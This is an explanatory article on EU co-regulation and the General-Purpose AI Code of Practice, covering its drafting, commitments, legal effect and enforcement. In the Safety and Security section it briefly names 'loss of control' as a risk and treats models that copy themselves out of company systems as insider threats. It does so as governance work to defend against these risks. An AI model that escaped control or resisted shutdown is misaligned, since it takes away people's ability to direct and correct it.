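# Co-regulation in EU AI governance and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

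## What co-regulation means in EU law and where it came from

Co-regulation is a way of making rules in which legislators set the aims in a law, companies and other private parties help write the detailed rules, and a public authority checks the result and can step in. The European Union's main use of it for advanced artificial intelligence is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires companies that provide the most capable AI models to assess and reduce the large-scale risks those models may pose, but does not specify which tests to run or when. Independent experts began drafting the Code in September 2024 to fill in these details, and AI companies, academics and campaign groups commented on the drafts. The Commission and the member states then assessed whether the Code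 covered the legal duties. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that refuse are still bound by the Act and must show compliance some other way.

In ordinary EU legislation, the Commission, the EU's executive, proposes rules, and the directly elected European Parliament and the Council, which consists of ministers from the national governments, adopt them. These rules bind everyone they cover. In self-regulation, companies or associations adopt rules for themselves without a mandate from any legislator, and they can later drop them. Co-regulation combines the two by basing detailed rules, which may be voluntary, on a binding law. A company that ignores the detailed rules must still comply with that law.

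### The New Approach of 1985

The EU used co-regulation long before it had a name for it. In the early 1980s, differing national product rules kept goods from crossing borders, and the Community (the EU's predecessor) had been responding with separate, highly technical directives for individual products. The Council's resolution on *a new approach to technical harmonization and standards* (1985) approved a division of labour in which legislators would write only the "essential requirements" of safety for wide families of products. Standards bodies, chiefly the private European associations CEN and CENELEC, would write the technical specifications.

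For example, legislators can require that a toy for a small child has no parts the child could swallow. The standard then sets how small a part must be to fail and how laboratories should measure it.

The standard remains voluntary, but manufacturers have an incentive to follow it because doing so spares them the burden of proof. National authorities must presume that a product made to the standard meets the essential requirements. A manufacturer may use another design but must then prove that the product is safe enough. Under the 1985 guidelines, that meant getting an attestation from an independent body, so following the standard was usually cheaper.

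Ministers kept some control over the process. They wanted the essential requirements worded precisely enough for authorities to enforce them even where no standard existed, and they wanted manufacturers, users, consumers and unions involved in the standards work. Any member state could contest a standard it thought too weak, and the Commission could have it removed from the official list after consulting a committee of national officials. National authorities could still withdraw a dangerous product from sale, even if its paperwork was in order.

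### The 2001 White Paper and the 2003 agreement

Sixteen years later, the European Commission proposed in its White Paper on European Governance (2001) to use the method well beyond product standards. It complained that adopting and implementing Community rules could take three years or more. It argued that under co-regulation, the people most affected would help prepare and enforce the implementing rules, contribute their practical knowledge, and comply more readily because they had a stake in the outcome.

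For co-regulation, the Commission required legislation to set the overall objectives, basic rights, means of enforcement and appeal, and monitoring. The organisations taking part had to be representative and accountable and follow open procedures. If the arrangement failed, or if some companies would not commit to it, public authorities could set the rules themselves.

The Commission cited product standards and the reduction of car emissions as proof that the method worked. However, European carmakers did not make enough progress on their promise to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars, and in 2009 the EU legislated binding limits.

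Under the proposal, members of the European Parliament stood to lose their say over details written by private parties, and in a technical field those details can be most of the policy. Romano Prodi, then President of the Commission, assured them that the new forms of regulation would not weaken Parliament's role, as Agence Europe reported in *Several MEPs welcome Prodi's proposal*. Parliament wanted firmer guarantees. According to the European Parliament's *Community legislation* file, its demands for self-regulation included the consent of both Parliament and Council before any use, and a list of everyone taking part in the negotiations, so that legislators could see who was missing. Parliament also asked for the power to review an arrangement and call for legislation in its place. For co-regulation, the corresponding idea was a "call-back" mechanism that would let legislators take back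 a matter they had entrusted to private parties.

The European Parliament, Council and Commission defined co-regulation and self-regulation in their *Interinstitutional agreement on better law-making* (2003). The Commission told ministers in *Better regulation* (2003) that these were the first definitions the three institutions had shared. In co-regulation, a legislative act "entrusts the attainment of the objectives defined by the legislative authority" to recognised parties in the field, such as companies, employers and trade unions, non-governmental organisations or associations. In self-regulation, the same sorts of parties adopt common guidelines "amongst themselves and for themselves".

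The agreement also laid out a procedure for co-regulation:

- The Commission explains to Parliament and Council why it proposes co-regulation. The law itself then marks out how far co-regulation may go, and what follows if a party breaks the agreement or the agreement fails.
- The private parties conclude a voluntary agreement on the practical arrangements. The Commission checks the draft against EU law and forwards it to Parliament and Council.
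- Where the law so provides, Parliament and Council have two months to react. Either can suggest amendments, or object to the agreement's entry into force and ask the Commission to propose legislation.

Parliament had wanted a full call-back procedure, and the Danish information site eu.dk describes the two-month period it got instead as a compromise. The right to object is weak because it applies only "where the law so provides", so it must be written into each law separately. In response, according to the European Parliament's *Better law making. Interinstitutional agreement* record, Parliament's committee recommended that Parliament refuse any co-regulation law that lacked explicit provisions on verification and call-back. It also recommended that Parliament reserve the right to go to court over self-regulatory rules that encroached on the legislature. The full Parliament adopted the committee's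 report in October 2003.

The Commission also had to ensure that any use of co-regulation or self-regulation was transparent, that the parties were representative, and that the arrangement added value for the general interest without harming competition or the single market. The three institutions ruled out both methods "where fundamental rights or important political options are at stake" or where rules must apply uniformly in every member state.

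These exclusions are broad, and the agreement contains no test for applying them. Read literally, they would have confined co-regulation to matters of little political importance that did not need uniform rules across the EU. Almost any contested rule involves a political option that somebody considers important. The uniformity exclusion is odder still, because the New Approach, which the Commission held up as the model, exists to give manufacturers the same product requirements across the whole market.

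### What the 2016 agreement kept

Very little of this survives. In April 2015 the European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, unions and other interest groups, asked for more law on co-regulation and self-regulation. The Committee's *Self-regulation and co-regulation* page summarises its view that neither the EU treaties nor national constitutions give these methods an enabling basis, so their principles and limits have to be quite clear. But a month later, the European Commission's *Proposal for an Interinstitutional Agreement on Better Regulation* (2015) mentioned neither term. Parliament and Council negotiated many changes, but the text that ministers endorsed in December, in the Council of the European Union's document of the same title (2015), still lacks both terms. The three institutions concluded the agreement on 13 April 2016, and it replaced the one from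 2003.

The definition of co-regulation, the exclusions and the right to object to a co-regulatory agreement are gone. The Commission must still justify its choice of legal instrument for each proposal, and must now also explain how the proposal is compatible with fundamental rights. There is a two-month period for objections, but it applies only to delegated acts, which are rules the Commission adopts under powers legislators have given it. It therefore does not cover a code drafted with private parties.

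The Commission's 2015 Better Regulation Toolbox, a manual for its own officials, defines co-regulation in nearly the same words as the 2003 agreement. But the Toolbox is guidance, and Verbruggen (2017), in *Private Regulation in EU Better Regulation*, concludes that an official definition no longer exists. Legislators could therefore design the arrangement in the AI Act as they liked. Whether the Code would have met the 2003 definition depends largely on who drafted it.

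### A policy that stayed mostly on paper

The disappearance of the 2003 rules drew little reaction, perhaps because hardly anyone had used them. Paul Verbruggen, a private-law scholar at Tilburg University, called the ambition to promote private regulation "a paper reality" after reviewing the record from 2002 to 2015.

Before proposing a law, the Commission writes an impact assessment that compares alternatives. Verbruggen cites counts by the policy analyst Andrea Renda, who found that six of the first 70 assessments, from 2003 to 2005, considered co-regulation, as did 21% of those from 2008 and 2009. These figures do not measure how often legislators chose it. A separate study of assessments from 2005 to 2007 found that the alternative considered was usually not to regulate at all.

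To assess how much co-regulation was used, Verbruggen relies on Van den Hoogen and Nowak's study of a database of co- and self-regulatory initiatives maintained by the Economic and Social Committee. New initiatives became more frequent between 2001 and 2005, then stopped abruptly. There were few compared with the EU's yearly output of legislation. Verbruggen calls this evidence circumstantial, and new entries may have stopped because people no longer updated the database. But research on particular fields also suggests that co-regulation was little used. In 2002 the Commission announced a scheme for environmental agreements in which a directive would set a precise target and a deadline and provide for monitoring and enforcement, while industry would choose the means. Six years later, the researcher Edward Best found that no such agreement existed.

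Verbruggen offers two tentative explanations. The first is that Parliament and Council had agreed to co-regulation in principle but were wary of using it, because each use took work away from them. The second is that the financial crisis discredited private rule-making. In September 2008 the French President, Nicolas Sarkozy, declared that self-regulation was finished as a cure for all problems. The crisis probably explains less than it seems to, because the share of impact assessments that considered co-regulation did not change between 2008 and 2009, although the share that considered self-regulation fell from 34% to 22%.

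His other, more convincing explanation is that the definitions did not fit what people were doing. The 2003 agreement assumed that legislators set an objective and private parties then carry it out. That suited product standards but little else. In advertising, for example, the Commission worried in the early 1990s that differing national codes would obstruct the single market, and it challenged the industry to coordinate them or face detailed legislation. The industry responded in 1992 by founding the European Advertising Standards Alliance, and the Commission later endorsed the alliance's approach. No law had entrusted the industry with this task, so it was not co-regulation as defined in 2003. It was hardly self-regulation either, because the Commission had pushed for it from the start and threatened legislation.

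Verbruggen's finding therefore applies to private regulation as a substitute for legislation, which was not put into practice. Private rules within legislation did well, and he lists EU laws on accounting standards, food hygiene, payments and timber imports that rely on them. The AI Act belongs with these laws because it came before the Code and provides for it. Nobody proposed the Code as an alternative to a law on AI models.

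### Two codes with public backing

The Audiovisual Media Services Directive, the EU's main law on broadcasting and video services, is a working example of co-regulation. Even before its 2018 revision, it required member states to encourage co-regulation and self-regulation. The revision tightened the terms, so national codes of conduct must now be broadly accepted by the main stakeholders, state their objectives clearly, and provide for regular, transparent and independent monitoring and effective enforcement with proportionate penalties. It also required video-sharing platforms to protect children from harmful material and the public from incitement to hatred, and required member states to encourage co-regulation in carrying out those duties.

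The Dutch system for rating programmes by age is one example of how this works in practice. Broadcasters and distributors classify their own material under a scheme called Kijkwijzer. An industry institute runs the scheme, and the national media regulator supervises the institute's work. Public backing here consists of minimum conditions that legislators set for the code and a regulator with its own powers. Co-regulation of this kind operates at national level, which the 2003 definitions did not cover.

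In 2018 Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and several advertising associations signed a Code of Practice on Disinformation, promising among other things to make political advertising more transparent and to act against fake accounts. The Commission had called for the code, but no law required anyone to sign it or keep to it. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an article from early 2025, recounts that critics soon objected to the lack of any enforcement mechanism. The Commission's own review in 2020 found that the companies applied the code unevenly and gave outsiders too little data to check their claims. A stronger version followed in 2022, with more signatories and much more detailed commitments. Twitter, by then owned by Elon Musk, withdrew in May 2023 and faced no consequences under the code.

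By then the EU had passed the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society and formally provides for codes of conduct. In February 2025 the Commission and a board of national regulators accepted the disinformation code as a code of conduct under that Act, effective 1 July 2025. According to the policy institute interface, very large platforms that sign must now have independent auditors check whether they keep their commitments. Signing remains voluntary, but interface adds that platforms outside a code must prove they meet equivalent standards.

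The legal backing added two things the 2018 code had lacked, an auditor and a legal duty that still applies if a company leaves the code. But companies can still choose their commitments, and they may choose fewer once those commitments have legal backing. In January 2025, shortly before the conversion, Google told the Commission that it would not build fact-checks into its search results or YouTube, and that it would withdraw from the code's commitments on fact-checking.

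Both cases concern what people may say and see, so on any ordinary reading they involve fundamental rights. Applied literally, the 2003 exclusion would have ruled out an EU-wide code on disinformation. By 2018 the exclusion had lapsed, and codes were being used in areas that the three institutions had once agreed to reserve for legislation.

### The AI Act in brief

Most of the AI Act concerns particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other companies can build into many products. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. The duties fall on providers, the companies that develop the models and place them on the EU market. Every provider must document its model, give information to the companies that build on it, have a policy for complying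 with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Some exceptions apply to open-source models.

The Act places heavier duties on providers of a smaller group of models, GPAI models with systemic risk, which it defines by their "high-impact capabilities". Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication). A provider can argue that its model does not belong in the group, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering.

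The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, facilitated the drafting of the Code and supervises GPAI providers. The AI Board, made up of member state representatives, assesses the Code together with the AI Office. Parliament has no vote on the Code and no two-month period in which to object to it.

The Act also uses the New Approach. The Commission can ask the European standards bodies for harmonised standards, which are technical standards that take legal effect once the Commission publishes their references in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that meets one gets a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities presume it meets the obligations the standard covers, just as with toys. No harmonised standard exists yet for GPAI models. Until one does, providers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but this gives them a weaker position than a presumption of conformity.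 Even specialists have confused the two. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* credits signatories with a presumption of conformity, which the Act reserves for harmonised standards.

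## How the Code was drafted and what it asks of companies

Article 56 of the AI Act, the legal basis for the Code, requires the AI Office to "encourage and facilitate" the drawing-up of codes of practice. The Office "may invite" all GPAI providers and the national authorities to take part, while civil society organisations, industry, academia and others "may support the process". The Office and the AI Board must aim to ensure that a code covers at least the providers' legal duties, identifies the type and nature of systemic risks, and contains proportionate measures for managing them. They must also aim for clear objectives and take account of all interested parties, including people affected by AI. Nobody has a right to take part, and the article does not specify who writes the text or who decides when participants disagree.

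*Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) points out that no other EU law fills that gap. A 2012 regulation governs the work of the European standards bodies, but codes of practice have no equivalent, so the Commission could design the procedure largely as it wished.

### Who wrote and who commented

The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) gave the drafting to chairs and vice-chairs, whom the Office would select from academics and other independent experts who volunteered. Candidates had to show that they knew the subject well, could run such a process, and had no financial or other interest that could affect their independence. The work was unpaid. Candidates had to declare their interests, but the Office said only that it might publish the declarations.

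It appointed 13 people. They included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who now works at Stanford (Euronews, 2024).

Everyone else joined the plenary, an online assembly of model providers, companies that build on their models, trade associations, campaign groups, copyright holders and academics. Organisations had to be in the Transparency Register, the EU's public list of lobbyists. Companies needed existing or planned operations in the EU. Campaign groups and rightsholders' bodies had to be present in the EU and represent a wider group. Academics could join from anywhere, but only as individuals. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening session on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024).

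The plenary had four working groups, and participants could join as many as they liked. The first covered transparency and copyright, the second covered the identification and assessment of systemic risks, the third covered technical measures against those risks, and the fourth covered companies' internal risk management. Under the call, the second group would start from the AI Office's proposal for a list of systemic risks, so the Office was involved in one of the most political questions from the beginning.

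Members of these groups commented on the drafts but did not write them. According to MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, each group had about 300 members, and only ten people, selected beforehand, could speak at a meeting. The others could answer online polls, submit written questions and fill in a questionnaire on each draft. The call allowed two weeks for written comments. The chairs, who were instructed to reflect the submissions "as far as possible", then decided what to use.

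Because the Code is addressed mainly to model providers, the chairs also met them in separate workshops during each drafting round. The first took place on 23 October 2024 under Chatham House rules, which let participants repeat what was said but not reveal who said it. The AI Office promised to give the plenary high-level minutes, according to the European Commission's *First workshop with general-purpose AI model providers*. Member states followed the drafting through the AI Board, whose subgroup on general-purpose AI also met the chairs, according to the timeline in the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. At least formally, neither the providers nor the member states wrote any of the text.

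### Three drafts and a missed deadline

The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024. The chairs and vice-chairs wrote it with support from the AI Office, using more than 430 replies to a public consultation and what they had heard at the October workshop. The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* lists the workshop as a source. The workshop gave providers their own meeting with the drafters before any draft existed, while most other participants had only the written consultation and the crowded opening session.

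The working groups discussed the draft the following week, and the chairs produced a second one by 19 December. Written comments were due by 15 January 2025, according to the European Commission's *Second draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. The third draft was due in mid-February, but the chairs took until 11 March because they wanted to reflect the feedback and make the text legally robust, as *The AI Act’s GPAI Code* reports. *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) proposed 18 commitments, 16 of them for models with systemic risk, and asked for comments by 30 March.

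Article 56 required a finished code by 2 May 2025, but the chairs missed that date. MediaLaws attributes the delay to the many criticisms of the third draft and reports that consultations with providers followed. The Commission published no further draft before the final text on 10 July, so most participants had nothing new to comment on for more than three months. Providers then had just over three weeks before their duties took effect.

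Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, compare this procedure favourably with ordinary standard-setting, in which the public usually has little say and participation fees can exclude smaller organisations. They think independent chairs who mediate between many participants could be a more accessible and legitimate alternative, but warn that participation can become a token gesture. That warning seems justified for the meetings, which had ten speaking slots for some 300 members.

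### Twelve commitments in three chapters

The final Code has twelve commitments, broken down into 40 measures. One commitment on transparency and one on copyright apply to all GPAI providers that sign. The other ten make up the Safety and Security chapter and apply only to providers of models with systemic risk.

Under the Transparency chapter, signatories document each model and keep the documentation up to date. They use a standard form covering topics including licensing, technical specifications, uses and datasets, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. They give relevant information to companies that build on the model, and to the AI Office when it asks. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. The chapter does not cover the public summary of training data, although Article 56 lists the summary's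 level of detail among the topics for a code. The AI Office developed a separate template for the summary.

The Copyright chapter commits signatories to a written policy for complying with EU copyright law. Their web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training, must avoid known piracy sites and obey robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages a site's owner wants left alone. Signatories must also take proportionate technical steps to stop their models from reproducing protected works, and name a contact for complaints. They must prohibit infringing uses in their terms or, if the model is open-source, warn users against such uses in its documentation (Gilbert + Tobin, *EU's General-Purpose AI Code*). The robots.txt measure was controversial. Marcelin and Apraxine (2025), in *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing from Parliament's research service, note that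 the file was created for a different purpose and that rightsholders find it too limited but have not agreed on a replacement. Following the chapter helps a company show that it has the copyright policy the AI Act requires, but does not settle whether the company has infringed copyright.

### One model's path through the Safety and Security chapter

The chairs wrote the third chapter on the assumption that only about five to 15 providers would have to meet the systemic-risk duties, as they explain in a statement that accompanies the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Act's computing threshold may cover more providers than that. It already covered about 33 models in July 2025, according to Soder and Prović.

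Suppose that one of these companies is training a new model and expects it to be much better at biology than its existing ones.

The company first needs a Safety and Security Framework, a document that explains how it assesses systemic risks and decides whether they are acceptable. The company must approve the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. The framework sets when the company will run quick tests during development, such as each time training has used a certain amount of computing power. It also describes the safeguards needed at each level of risk, estimates when one of the company's models will reach the next level, and assigns responsibility within the company. Some companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, already had such policies.

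**Identifying risks.** Every signatory must assess four risks:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm*: the model could make attacks or accidents with such materials easier or more damaging.
- *Loss of control*: people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- *Cyber offence*: the model could enable sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale.
- *Harmful manipulation*: the model could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

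The company must also look for other systemic risks. The Code lists examples to consider, including major accidents, threats to privacy and the concentration of power. For each risk it identifies, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. One scenario might be that a biology graduate with little laboratory experience uses the model to grow a dangerous virus.

**Evaluation.** The company then tests the model with methods that are at least state of the art, including open-ended testing for unexpected abilities. For the virus scenario, it could compare how well novices plan a similar but harmless experiment with and without the model. It must involve independent outside evaluators or justify in its later report why an exception applies. Finally, it estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, using either numbers or words such as "moderate".

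For each of the four risks, the company must have defined measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. The Code does not set these tiers. Suppose the company's lowest tier for biological risk covers models that help no more than a textbook would. A model in the middle tier could help a novice complete steps they could not complete alone, and one in the highest tier could help an expert make a virus more dangerous. The tests put the new model in the middle tier. The company's framework accepts that tier only with extra safeguards, so the company cannot release the model yet. It must also leave a safety margin, for instance because its tests may have missed some of what the model can do.

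**Mitigations.** The company trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, filters its answers and gives only vetted laboratories access to its most advanced biology functions. The Code gives such measures as examples and lets the company choose, but the safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to get around them.

The company must also protect the model against theft. At a minimum, it must design its defences to stop insiders and outside groups without state backing. The Code describes such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals working for several months with a budget of up to €1 million. Under the Code, insiders include AI models that might copy themselves out of the company's systems. Once its safeguards are in place, the company repeats the assessment and may release the model if it finds the remaining risk acceptable.

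By the time of release, the company must send the AI Office a Model Report that justifies this decision and states what would invalidate it. The report must include all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The company may take up to 15 more business days to submit the full report if it provides an interim version and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. It must update the report when the justification no longer holds, and generally every six months for its most capable models. The public receives at most a summary of the report.

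A company can release a model without the AI Office's approval. The company sets and applies the criteria for release, and the Office may see its full reasoning only once the model is on sale. Torchio and Goodger call this dangerous because regulators may learn of a new capability too late. Torchio and Goodger want interim reports before release.

**Incidents.** Suppose that, three months after release, attackers use the model to cripple a power grid beyond quick repair. The company has two days from learning of the model's involvement to send the AI Office an initial report. The deadline depends on the harm:

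| Harm in which the model was involved | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company must report an incident if it reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm, even without proof. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

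### Whether the Code counts as co-regulation

Under the 2003 definition of co-regulation, a legislative act entrusts recognised parties in the field with achieving the legislators' objectives. The Code is clearly based on such an act, the AI Act.

The legislators also defined the objectives, but only loosely. They required providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and left the type and nature of those risks to a code of practice. The chairs chose four risks that every signatory must assess and so decided part of what the objective meant, which is a bigger decision than setting the size at which a toy part counts as a choking hazard.

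The word "entrusts" fits poorly because Article 56 gives the task to the AI Office and lets it invite others to help. If the Code had failed, the Commission could have written common rules itself.

The clause on "recognised parties in the field" fits the Code worst. Companies and campaign groups, the kinds of parties described in the 2003 agreement, were in the plenary, but the Commission appointed individuals to write the Code, partly because they had no stake in the outcome. Under the 2003 procedure, the private parties would have concluded an agreement and the Commission would have checked it. Here the Commission's appointees wrote the text, and companies could sign it or refuse. Signing is the nearest equivalent to the old voluntary agreement, but companies can no longer change the wording when they sign.

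The Code therefore falls outside the 2003 definition, mainly because the Commission kept so much control. It still fits the broader idea of co-regulation, since the chairs were not officials and public authorities assessed their work. But the Commission chose the drafters, oversaw the drafting and helped assess the result, so its assessment was less independent than a review of rules an industry had written for itself.

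Scholars classify the Code differently, and in *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, Cornelia Kutterer and Theodoros Karathanasis treat it as co-regulation. They consider its closest precedent to be the codes of conduct under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which also link voluntary commitments to official oversight. The two kinds of code are more alike in legal function than in authorship. Under the privacy law, associations that represent companies prepare the codes and submit them to the authorities, whereas independent experts wrote the AI Code. The article's description of the AI Act's arrangement as "industry-driven" therefore does not fit the Code.

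In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) classify the Code as industry self-regulation and worry that the discretion it leaves to providers could weaken the constraints on AI agents, systems that act with little human oversight. Torchio and Goodger call it soft law, meaning rules without binding force of their own. That label describes the Code's legal effect and is compatible with calling it either self-regulation or co-regulation.

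The Code most resembles self-regulation in its Safety and Security chapter, where each company writes its own framework, sets its own risk tiers and decides which risks are acceptable. The glossary defines "best practice" as what providers of these models accept as best, although many measures require the state of the art, which must go beyond best practice. But the companies write their frameworks to meet duties in the AI Act and must show the results to the authority that enforces it, so this is not self-regulation in the strict sense.

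## What signing the Code does in law and how it is enforced

A company has the same duties under the AI Act whether or not it signs the Code. Article 53 sets the duties of every GPAI provider, and Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. Signing changes how a company shows that it has met those duties and how closely the AI Office is likely to question it.

### The routes to compliance

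Articles 53(4) and 55(2) let a provider rely on a harmonised standard or, until one exists, on a code of practice. A provider that does neither must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Neither article defines adequate means, which leaves the Commission a good deal of discretion.

As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested a standard for GPAI models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing the service keeps up to date. In May 2023 the Commission requested standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but the standards bodies missed two deadlines and the first standard did not appear until October 2026. At that pace, a standard for GPAI models requested now would arrive in about 2030. By choosing when to make the request, the Commission largely controls how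 long the Code stays in use.

In August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board completed their adequacy assessment and found that the Code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and that providers can use it to demonstrate compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* calls it "an adequate voluntary tool". The assessment covered the text of the Code, not any particular company's compliance, and each signatory must still carry out the measures it signed up to.

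The assessment also did not create a presumption of conformity, which only a harmonised standard can give. In a dispute, a company can offer its compliance with the Code as evidence, but the Commission decides how much that proves.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The original Article 56 gave the Commission two ways to move from a voluntary code towards binding rules. Under Article 56(6), it could approve a code through an implementing act, a legal measure that puts a law into effect, and give it "general validity" across the EU. The article did not define that term, so it is unclear whether approval would have bound companies that had not signed. Under Article 56(9), the Commission could write common rules itself if no code was ready by 2 August 2025 or the code was inadequate. Either step required the examination procedure, in which a committee of member state representatives votes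 on the Commission's draft and can block it.

The Commission can no longer give a code general validity. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a regulation of 8 July 2026 that amended the AI Act, removed this power by replacing Article 56(6). Recital 41 in the preamble explains that formal approval is not strictly necessary because codes have "limited legal effect" and grant no presumption of conformity. This reasoning is partly circular, since approval was the one step that might have given a code a wider effect.

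The new text also reduces the role of the AI Board. Under the old wording, the AI Office and the Board assessed a code together and published a joint finding. Now the Commission makes the assessment, though it must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion (both wordings are in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The member states have therefore lost their equal part in the adequacy assessment as well as their vote on approval.

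Article 56(9) remains unchanged, but it lets the Commission write common rules only under narrow conditions. Because the chairs finished the Code before 2 August 2025, the Commission can write such rules only if it finds a code inadequate, either by reversing its 2025 finding or by rejecting a revised version. The 2001 White Paper would have let public authorities step in when some companies would not commit, but under Article 56(9) a company's refusal to sign is not a ground for common rules. The Commission therefore cannot extend a successful code to companies that reject it and has to enforce the Act against them case by case.

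After the amendments, Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still mention an "approved" code, although the approval procedure no longer exists. According to recital 41, providers should be able to rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. A recital only guides interpretation, but a court would probably follow this one, because otherwise the Code would have little purpose.

### Google, xAI and Meta

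As of 9 September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI. The others are Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, ServiceNow, WRITER, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Almawave, Dweve, AI Studio Delta and Open Hippo. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, which announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, was not on the list, and neither were the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. Other counts differ, probably because some include xAI and the Commission updates the list as it confirms signatures.

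The European Commission has explained in a set of questions and answers how it treats companies that sign and companies that do not. Applied to Google, xAI and Meta, its terms work out roughly as follows:

| | Google (whole Code) | xAI (safety chapter only) | Meta (not signed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing compliance on systemic risk | Follows the Code | Follows the Code | Justifies its own measures |
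| Showing compliance on transparency and copyright | Follows the Code | Justifies its own measures | Justifies its own measures |
| Comparing its measures with the Code | Not needed | Suggested for transparency and copyright | Suggested for all its duties |
| Supervision | Focuses on whether it keeps to the Code | Focuses on the Code for safety only | May involve more requests for information and model access |

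Companies that reject the Code, such as Meta, may choose different safeguards, but the Commission expects them to explain why those safeguards are sufficient. It suggests that they compare their safeguards with the Code, which it calls a gap analysis, and this gives the Code some influence over them. The Commission may also ask these companies for more information, including details of changes to a model throughout its life. Its stated reason is that it knows less about how they comply.

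As a non-signatory, Meta avoids the Code's specific deadlines. If one of its models with systemic risk helped to disrupt a power grid, Article 55 of the Act would require Meta to report the incident "without undue delay", while a signatory would have two days. The Commission could still argue that a report from Meta after two weeks was too late, but it would have to rely on the Act's vaguer wording.

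Signatories also get some leniency. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that companies might need time to implement the whole Code, especially the cybersecurity measures. It said it would not necessarily treat incomplete implementation just after signing as a broken commitment, but would assume good faith and work with the company. It set no end date for this leniency, but it gave the Code's newness as the reason, and that reason has become weaker with time.

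Signing can also reduce a fine, because Article 101 of the Act requires the Commission to take commitments made in a code into account when it sets the amount.

A signatory may withdraw at any time. It would then be in Meta's position, with the same legal duties but having to explain more about how it complies. Leaving therefore has more serious consequences than it did for Twitter in 2023, when no such law backed the disinformation code. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, but signatories must sign any updated version, so they could refuse stricter terms.

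Most of these terms are Commission policy and do not appear in the Act, so the Commission could change how it treats signatories without new legislation.

### How the signatories and the AI Office interpret the Code

The Code leaves a lot to interpretation, and signatories meet in a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to discuss how to apply it. At the Taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office explained how companies could use data on how people use a model after release to improve their risk assessments. It also went through the copyright measure that requires signatories to let rightsholders get information about their web crawlers and how these treat robots.txt, as CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports.

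The meeting's most consequential topic was "marginal-risk" clauses in companies' safety frameworks, which apply when a competitor releases a potentially unsafe model and the company considers advancing its own model's capabilities in response. If every company has such a clause, the least careful company can loosen the limits of all the others. The usual argument for the clauses is that one more such model adds little to the existing danger. The AI Office told signatories to use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. The companies write the frameworks themselves, and the effect of this advice depends largely on what the AI Office will accept as exceptional.

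The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gives a detailed legal reading of the Code's commitment on who inside a company must manage systemic risk. The Code divides this work into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and the report provides a checklist for assigning these roles. It examines the Code's wording, context and purpose, much as a lawyer would examine legislation. Although the Code remains voluntary, anyone who wants to rely on it now has to read it in almost the same way.

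### The first requests for information

The duties of GPAI providers took effect on 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers, describes supervision before August as very cooperative. He found the new document, titled "Simple request for information", less simple than its title suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on Article 55. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers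 and for companies that build on GPAI models.

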